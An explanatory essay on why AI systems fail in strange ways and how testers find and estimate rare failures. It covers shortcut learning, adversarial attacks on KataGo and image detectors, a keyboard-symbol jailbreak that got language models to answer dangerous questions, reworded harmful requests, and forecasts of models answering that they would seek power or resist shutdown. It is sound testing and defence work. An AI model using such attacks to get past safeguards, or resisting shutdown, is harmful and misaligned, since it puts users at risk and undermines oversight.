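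Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that Phil Root, a DARPA official, told this story to Paul Scharre for Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. It is one person's recollection of one exercise, and Scharre said the result did not show what AI could do by 2023. The example is still useful because almost any human sentry would investigate a box with giggling coming from inside it.

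The fourth case is the experimental US Air Force target recogniser that stayed confident while it was mostly wrong. It had performed well when searching for a single missile with one sensor at an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell sharply when testers switched to another sensor and had it search for several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Because the testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, the result doesn't show which change mattered most, though people often attribute the failure to the new viewing angle.

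### Where these failures come from

Many strange failures happen because a model learned to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a model trained on pictures of cows in pastures may fail to recognize cows on beaches because it learned to rely on the grass.

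A model may rely on such a cue even when the training data contains a better one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Suppose a launcher's shape gives the right label for 98 per cent of training pictures and a desert background does so for 90 per cent, but the background is easier to extract. The network may then depend mainly on the background, even though the shape is more predictive.

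*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rely less on superficial cues if those cues are not too reliable early in training. Engineers could therefore vary the backgrounds from the start instead of trying to correct the model later. Later correction is difficult partly because engineers can't simply repair one layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined four kinds of image network and found that shortcuts spread through the whole network.

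Some of the cues are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in a picture's pixels. They recompressed a large set of training pictures to link each class, such as a breed of dog, to its own compression setting, and trained models on versions of the set in which this link ranged from absent to perfect.

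As the link grew stronger, the models relied more on compression. With strong links, they also became clearly worse at recognising ordinary pictures. Yet their accuracy rose on test pictures with the same artificial link. A test set from the same source as the training data can therefore make a faulty model look better than a sound one.

Such links also arise naturally. Stojnić and colleagues found that, among about 40 million captioned pictures from the web, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. If an armed force photographed most launchers with one drone and most lorries with another, a model could learn to tell the cameras apart. The Air Force's change of sensor might have exposed such a shortcut, although the new angle could explain the failure equally well.

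Another cause is that no training set covers more than a tiny part of what a system may meet. A detector for 10 types of vehicle on 10 kinds of terrain, from 6 angles, in 5 kinds of weather and 4 seasons, with 5 kinds of camouflage and 3 sensors, would face 180,000 combinations. A set of 100,000 pictures could not include each combination once, and real collections cover some combinations far more than others. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies such failures, explained after the Air Force test that armed forces may have plenty of overhead pictures and very few of any other type. They cannot easily photograph Chinese missiles from a new angle, whereas civilian car developers can photograph more pedestrians when they need to.

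Models can also respond to changes that should make no difference. In one case, rewording a résumé changed which of two candidates ranked higher. People do this too, and a pollster can get different answers by rephrasing a question. But a careful recruiter would not change her decision because of a date format.

The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Language models normally choose words partly at random, but some variation remains even when this randomness is set to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the remaining sources. A computer rounds its intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model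 picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

### Why a list of examples is not enough

An engineer can describe a bridge's weakness with one number. If the limit is 20 tonnes, a driver can tell whether a lorry is too heavy to cross. The detector's weakness is harder to describe. We know that it misses people in boxes, behind trees and turning somersaults, but we can't tell from those examples whether it would find someone under an umbrella or a tarpaulin.

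Fixing the known examples may only shift the fault to other cases. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround each other's stones. By 2022, Go programs already played far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the best. It induced KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the group. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

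KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, and it stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The attacker's win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence. Another attacker found a different weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

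The researchers also tried nine rounds of attack and repair. The final program usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker beat it 81 per cent of the time. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

These results show that passing the test that exposed a fault is weak evidence that the fault has gone. Repairs may still be useful, since the repaired programs were often harder to beat when they had more time to search for a move. The attackers could also practise against the programs as much as they liked. An enemy who captures a targeting system might have that opportunity, but most job applicants would not. The experiments also date from 2024.

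Go also shows that human descriptions can fail to match what a network has learned. Human players saw the different rings as almost the same problem and found them about equally easy to defend against. But KataGo's training on some rings did not carry over smoothly to the rest. A military tester faces a similar difficulty if she sorts pictures by weather and terrain while the model responds to image compression.

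Diagnostic tools only partly solve this. Engineers often use heat maps to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that these maps can change after small alterations to the picture and that models may use features people cannot notice. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a single formal definition of a shortcut.

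### The case that strange failures have findable causes

A sceptic could reply that a failure is strange only until someone investigates it. One problem with MyInterview was immediately clear from the transcript, where software had treated German as English. The Marines' success makes sense given that the detector was trained on people walking. The training data probably explains even the Air Force failure.

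OpenAI solved a stranger case in 2026. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit developed gradually, without the sudden drop in a test score that usually points engineers to a particular change.

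The goblin mentions came from a training reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage good answers in that style, but it accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other answers. Further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the reward.

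This is good evidence that engineers can trace odd behaviour to an ordinary mistake. But OpenAI had the training records and millions of conversations in which the same word kept appearing, and an employer who buys a screener has neither. A failure that affects one applicant in 5,000, in a different way each time, would also leave much less evidence than the repeated use of "goblin".

The two views are compatible. Most strange failures probably have causes that someone with enough access could find. But an assessor usually has to decide without that access and before the failure happens, and explaining a failure afterwards doesn't help the person it harmed. The practical aim is therefore to find as many failures as possible before the system is used.

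### How testers search

#### Changing what should not matter

The simplest method is to change something irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. Bavarian Broadcasting did this with the bookshelf. An employer can do the same by changing a résumé's font, date format or file type, and a military tester can reorder the fields in a target record. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because if two versions of the same application get different scores, something is wrong.

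Testers also need to make changes that should alter the answer, because software that gave every applicant 6 out of 9 would pass any test that used only irrelevant changes. Good examples are reading German aloud in an English test, deleting a nurse's licence from an application, and submitting a silent recording.

Testers can find out which cue a model uses by separating cues that appeared together in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this design for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The testers then combine task A with cue B and see whether the robot follows the task or the cue. The table applies the idea to an invented detector whose training pictures showed launchers in deserts and lorries in cities.

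| Test pictures | Share that the detector labels "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Launchers in a desert | 96% |
| Launchers in a city | 35% |
| Lorries in a desert | 60% |
| Lorries in a city | 2% |

If testers used only the familiar pairings, in the first and last rows, the detector would look excellent. The other two rows show that the desert influences the detector more than the vehicle does. This method works well when testers already suspect the background, but it won't reveal a cue that nobody thought to change.

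#### Searching for the worst case

In adversarial search, a program looks for inputs that make the system fail. It changes an input, keeps the change if it brings the system closer to failing, and then tries another. Suppose a detector gives a picture of a launcher a score of 0.97 and counts anything above 0.5 as a launcher. The program tries covering each small square of the picture, leaves covered the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. The score falls to 0.85, then 0.66, then 0.41, and the detector now misses the launcher. If all three squares cover only the launcher's shadow, the testers also have evidence that the detector relies on the shadow.

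The program does not need to see inside the system. In the Go experiments, the attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal settings. A buyer can therefore use the method if the vendor allows enough queries. The results give little information about how often failures occur, because a search can find a failure that normal users would almost never meet. This limitation matters less for a weapon, because an enemy may search for the same failure.

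#### Finding the likeliest route to failure

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches a simulation for plausible failures. A search program controls disturbances such as fog, sensor noise and delayed messages. Its score is higher when it pushes the system closer to failure and when the disturbances it uses are likely to occur. Over many runs, it learns which likely sequences of disturbances push the system toward failure.

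For example, a simulated targeting system might mark the wrong building after one sensor fault that happens once in a million missions. It might also do so when a cloud hides the site, a message arrives ten seconds late and two vehicles cross paths. If these three events are independent and each happens in one mission in 20, they coincide about once in 8,000 missions. The method would favour this second route because it is 125 times as likely, though a person listing dramatic faults might well overlook it.

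The search can find only failures that the simulation can produce. If the simulated database always matches the simulated buildings, the search won't find an outdated record like the one for the school in Minab. The likelihoods depend on the numbers that engineers enter for each disturbance.

#### Expert red teams

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail. The eight Marines made an effective red team because they understood how soldiers approach a position and felt free to be silly. An employer could give four recruiters and a careers adviser a day to get an unqualified candidate's application past a screener. They might try a job title that sounds senior, a certificate that does not exist, or a list of skills copied from the advertisement.

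People are good at inventing tricks that make sense to a person, such as a disguise, but poor at finding faults in compression or rounding, which a program can search for much faster. Schneier and Sanders also describe how researchers got language models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words with keyboard symbols, a trick that would never fool a person. A red team therefore needs someone who knows how models fail as well as people who know the job.

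#### Grouping the failures

Once testers have collected failures, they can look for what the failures have in common. Suppose a detector makes 60 errors on 1,000 pictures, and 45 of the errors come from the 200 pictures with snow. The error rate is 22.5 per cent with snow and about 2 per cent without it. Snow may be causing the extra errors, and the testers can check this by adding snow to pictures that the detector got right.

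Testers need to confirm any link they suspect. If they compare errors across 100 irrelevant labels and accept any link that chance would produce one time in 20, about five labels will seem linked to errors by chance alone. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) shows how to confirm such a link. The researchers trained sound recognisers on recordings that paired a target sound with a misleading one, such as birds with wind. They looked for sounds that recurred in explanations of the recognisers' decisions, then compared performance with and without the misleading sound.

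Removing a cue that was present in training hurt the recognition of birds, cars, applause and liquids. It made no significant difference for dogs with clocks, so the model did not always learn to use such a cue as a shortcut. Grouping can reduce dozens of odd errors to a few testable causes, but a failure that has happened only once can't be grouped with others.

### Writing the failure down

A useful record of a failure includes what happened and how far anyone has checked it. The example below uses the Curious Thing test. Its expected result and suggested next tests are not from the published account.

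| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | A German encyclopedia article, read aloud in answer to English questions |
| Expected result | The lowest English score, or abstention |
| Actual result | 6 out of 9 |
| Nearest correct case | 8.5 out of 9 for ordinary answers in English |
| Repeatability | The same score on both attempts |
| Cause | Not established |
| Next tests | Other languages, invented words, silence, several speakers |

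The nearest correct case matters because the failure begins somewhere between it and the failed input. Testers could mix English and German in different proportions and see where the score starts to fall. A buyer can use the entry on repeatability to decide what to do next. The score was the same both times, so running the interview again would not have exposed the error.

When the cause of a failure is unknown, "not established" is a better entry than a plausible guess. If an engineer listed "viewing angle" as the cause of the Air Force failure, the next team might collect more overhead pictures and leave a sensor problem unfixed.

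### Whether stronger models fail more predictably

Stronger models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, but an assessor also needs to know whether the remaining mistakes are easier to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

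The researchers ran each task five times with identical instructions. They also rephrased the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20 per cent of the time. Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed:

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

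An agent that always fails scores as well on this measure as one that always succeeds, because a user can plan for both. The measure tracks predictability, not skill, so evaluators also have to report accuracy.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem.

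Recent models did better in other respects. Their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, which weakens the claim that models are equally confident when right and wrong. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. But a model's confidence can be right on average without being lower on the answers it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. On the research tasks, models' confidence had not become noticeably better at separating good answers from bad ones, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

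Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Many had more trouble with rephrased instructions, though the latest models had generally improved a little. This is the opposite of what an engineer might expect, and it means that testing only for technical faults would overstate the models' reliability.

Faulty tests can also make a model look stranger than it is. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked noticeably less predictable on the full set, where an agent could solve a task, report high confidence and be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Testers should check the expected answer before recording a strange failure.

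The study's limits matter for hiring and targeting. It used two benchmarks with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. Developers have since released stronger models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks and judge. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so reducing the number of failures does not necessarily reduce harm.

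*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models make the same mistake each time they fail or different ones. It splits error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes from run to run, and defines "incoherence" as the variance share of the total error.

Suppose a model writes a program ten times, and eight versions pass a test. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.20. The average result is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance, and the incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80 per cent. A model that failed all ten times would have an incoherence of zero. On a single pass-or-fail test like this one, incoherence equals the success rate, so greater incoherence isn't always bad.

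The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors varied. Difficulty explains some of this, since hard questions need more thought. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

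Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support this for the tasks they tested, where the training goal was fairly clear. They caution that a badly chosen goal could still produce consistent errors.

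Both studies found that more capable models are not reliably more consistent. Their findings on reasoning can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues found that models built to reason were generally more reliable than others. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, but that unusually long answers to a given question still tended to be less consistent.

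Random errors affect different job applicants each time, while a repeated error, such as marking people down for a plain background, always affects the same ones.

Averaging several answers reduces random variation but not bias, so the two need different remedies. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a screener's scores for one résumé typically vary by 10 points around their average, the average of four runs will typically vary by about 5. But if the screener rewards bookshelves, the average will still include that effect, with less random variation around it.

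Averaging also has to happen before anyone acts, because a strike can't be repeated. Staff can first ask for the same target recommendation ten times and compare the results.

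## Estimating how often rare failures happen

Testers need to estimate how often a system fails, because a strange failure they find might happen once a day or once a century, and finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. The most direct way to estimate the rate is to run many tests and count the failures.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a screener has an unknown probability p of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. An assessor gives it n qualified applicants, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it passes them all. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95 per cent is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

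(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 tests if the system fails none of them, and more if it fails any.

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper confidence bound | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
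|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

An assessor must count every test run, including any the vendor discarded. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 decisions has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row, so a vendor who starts again after each failed run will eventually get a run with no failures.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing the test without a failure. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74 per cent. Developers who want to pass therefore need either a system that fails much less often than required or a longer test that allows a few failures.

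AI developers often report that they found no failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 930.

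### Failure counts at scale

A system that fails in 1 of every 10,000 decisions will fail ten times on average in 100,000 decisions. The actual number will usually be between 4 and 17, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 22,000. Much lower rates still produce failures if enough people use a system. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times a day at that volume.

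Halving the allowed failure rate doubles the number of tests needed. The commander who wanted less than a one in ten chance of any mistake in 13,000 strikes needed a mistake rate of about 1 in 123,000. Showing that rate would take nearly 370,000 tests without a mistake.

A computer can quickly test a hiring system on 30,000 applicants, but someone has to determine which applicants are qualified. If an expert needs five minutes for each, the work takes 2,500 hours, or more than a year for one person. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million would take that person about 125 years.

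### Why testing cannot show the lowest rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a claim that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They based this on the expected wait for a single failure.

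| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would not be enough to estimate the failure rate confidently. Fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement did not help either. In data from one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

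Engineers can also run three separately written programs and use the majority answer. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing cannot establish independence at such low rates. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent programs would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

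In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among three of them may be less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent.

The expected wait can be much shorter for systems that receive inputs infrequently, because testers can run those inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had only one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers gain little by speeding it up. Screeners and target recognisers are more like the slow system than an autopilot, because they make separate decisions that a computer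 can replay quickly. Their tests are slow because an expert needs time to judge each answer.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period without failures says about the future. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the assessor starts with no opinion about that rate. After a clean period of length t₀, the probability of getting through a further period t without failure is then:

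t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. The same formula works almost exactly for numbers of decisions. A screener that has made 30,000 decisions without a failure has a 91 per cent chance of making the next 3,000 without one, a 50 per cent chance for the next 30,000, and a 13 per cent chance for a year with 200,000 applications.

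This result favours expanding a system's use in small steps. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for self-driving cars, with safe operation on a small scale supporting use on a somewhat larger one. The approach works only if the operator notices failures. A car crash is obvious, but a hiring screener can appear to have no failures because nobody checked the applicants it rejected.

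Littlewood and Strigini also showed why fixing faults improves reliability less as testing continues. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later fixes tend to prevent fewer failures. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

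A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so tests without failures from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired system.

### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system's reliability before testing it. The vendor may have built similar products, and engineers may have analysed the code. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

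The danger is that a conclusion can rest entirely on a confident prior rather than on the test results. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a system will probably run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. She can reach that conclusion only if she more or less believed it before testing.

Conservative Bayesian methods limit this danger. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who states only beliefs she has strong evidence for, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range. Many full prior distributions are consistent with those beliefs. The method updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

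Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before testing, that a screener fails no more than once in 100,000 decisions, and has no further opinion. The requirement is 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean tests, her confidence that the screener meets the requirement is at least:

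0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/10,000))

This reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 clean tests, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. If she had started with 50 per cent confidence instead of 90, she would need about 33,000, so a weak prior saves nothing. (The two kinds of 95 per cent differ slightly in meaning. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the screener meets the requirement, while the 3/n rule describes how rarely a worse system would pass.)

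The 90 per cent figure needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. But someone must have shown that each of those eight products failed less than once in 100,000 decisions, which takes about 300,000 failure-free decisions per product. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between programs.

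An assessor who chooses a cautious prior can still make other mistakes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies these methods to self-driving cars, warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce overoptimistic results and that some targets will remain too high to verify. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that incomplete records can cause a similar problem. Its invented example is a log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor who tried to allow for the missing detail could still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Logs for screeners and targeting systems should therefore record whether each error was a false alarm or a miss.

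### Why AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule requires independent tests that represent real use, a system that stays the same, and a way to recognise every failure. All of these conditions are doubtful for AI systems.

#### Related tests

Testers often produce many test cases by altering a few originals. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, producing 7,725 requests. Rewordings of the same request can produce very different results. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. But 25 versions of one request still share a topic, so they provide less evidence than 25 unrelated requests.

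Suppose an employer tests a screener on 1,200 résumés, each in 25 wordings, and sees no failures in 30,000 tests. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent tests that would be about as informative:

30,000 ÷ (1 + 24 × r)

Here r measures how strongly results agree across wordings of the same résumé, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and 24 is the number of extra wordings of each résumé.

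| Agreement within a résumé (r) | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 13,600 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 0.2 | 5,200 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |

Even slight agreement more than doubles the bound. The correction is only approximate for rare events. The employer can't estimate r from a run with no failures, so it has to assume a value or estimate one from an earlier version that failed more often. The employer would do better to use more résumés and fewer wordings of each.

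Statisticians can also build doubts about whether tests are independent into the assessment, as Salako and Zhao do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Related work has found that even small departures from independence can considerably change the conclusion.

#### Changing conditions, opponents and versions

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a screener fails on 1 in 10,000 office applications and 1 in 100 care-work applications, and the employer tested it only on office applications. If care workers later make up 5 per cent of applicants, the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 1,700, which testing more office applications would not have revealed.

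A failure rate based on chance failures no longer applies when an opponent can cause the failures deliberately. A camouflage pattern that defeats a detector may appear by chance in one picture in a million, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every launcher and make the detector miss them all.

If a vendor updates its model every month, the employer would need to run 30,000 new tests each month to keep the same bound. It can automate many of these tests if it has stored the correct answers.

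Finally, testers count only the failures they have defined. If they had defined failure as giving an applicant no score, the video-interview software that responded to bookshelves could have passed every test.

### Getting more from fewer tests

Ordinary testing is inefficient when failures are rare, because the model passes nearly every test and each pass provides little information. Researchers have recently adapted three older statistical techniques to language models. All three rely on the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a model that succeeds on a prompt once may still have some probability of failing on it.

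The probability of a harmful answer is often above zero for models that look safe. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times.

#### Extreme-value forecasting

Flood engineers use extreme-value statistics to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the same branch of statistics to predict the worst prompt among many thousands from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The method has four steps:

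1. Collect prompts of the kind the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate, for each one, the probability that the model fails. Testers can ask the same prompt many times, or calculate the probability of a particular bad answer directly from the model.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities, convert them to a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line that relates them to how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

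In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous value. On the fitted line, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 50 for the worst in 100,000.

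Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They compared forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts with the actual results. Their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Their method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

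A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release. It is too imprecise to show that a system meets a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 when the forecast is 1 in 20,000. The line depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual sample can change its slope. The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and they assumed that the prompts in use would resemble the test prompts.

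#### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, testers collect answers from an altered copy of the model in which the failure is more common, then correct for the alteration. They weight each failure by the probability of that exact answer in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of all the answers collected, estimates the original model's failure rate.

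Suppose testers collect 500 answers from a copy that fails 20 per cent of the time, and see 100 failures. If each failing answer is 2,000 times as likely in the copy as in the original model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. If the testers had collected 500 answers from the original instead, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

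Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evidence is weakest for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, because they usually checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, that many samples will contain no failures 37 per cent of the time, and one comparison of the two methods left out the prompts for which direct sampling found none.

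The 500 samples also cover only one prompt, so they don't replace the 30,000 tests in the 3/n rule. A screener might misread one résumé once in 10,000 runs and another every time. To estimate a rate for all applicants, testers must repeat the procedure for many résumés and combine the results.

Angell and colleagues tried this on 7,725 reworded requests. They used the estimates for 30 per cent of the requests to predict the worst results in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they describe the split as random, so versions of the same request may have fallen into both parts, which would have made the task easier than predicting the response to a new topic.

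Two other groups have estimated lower rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2. The researchers chose events whose true probability they could establish separately, such as the appearance of particular words. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the altered copy of the model.

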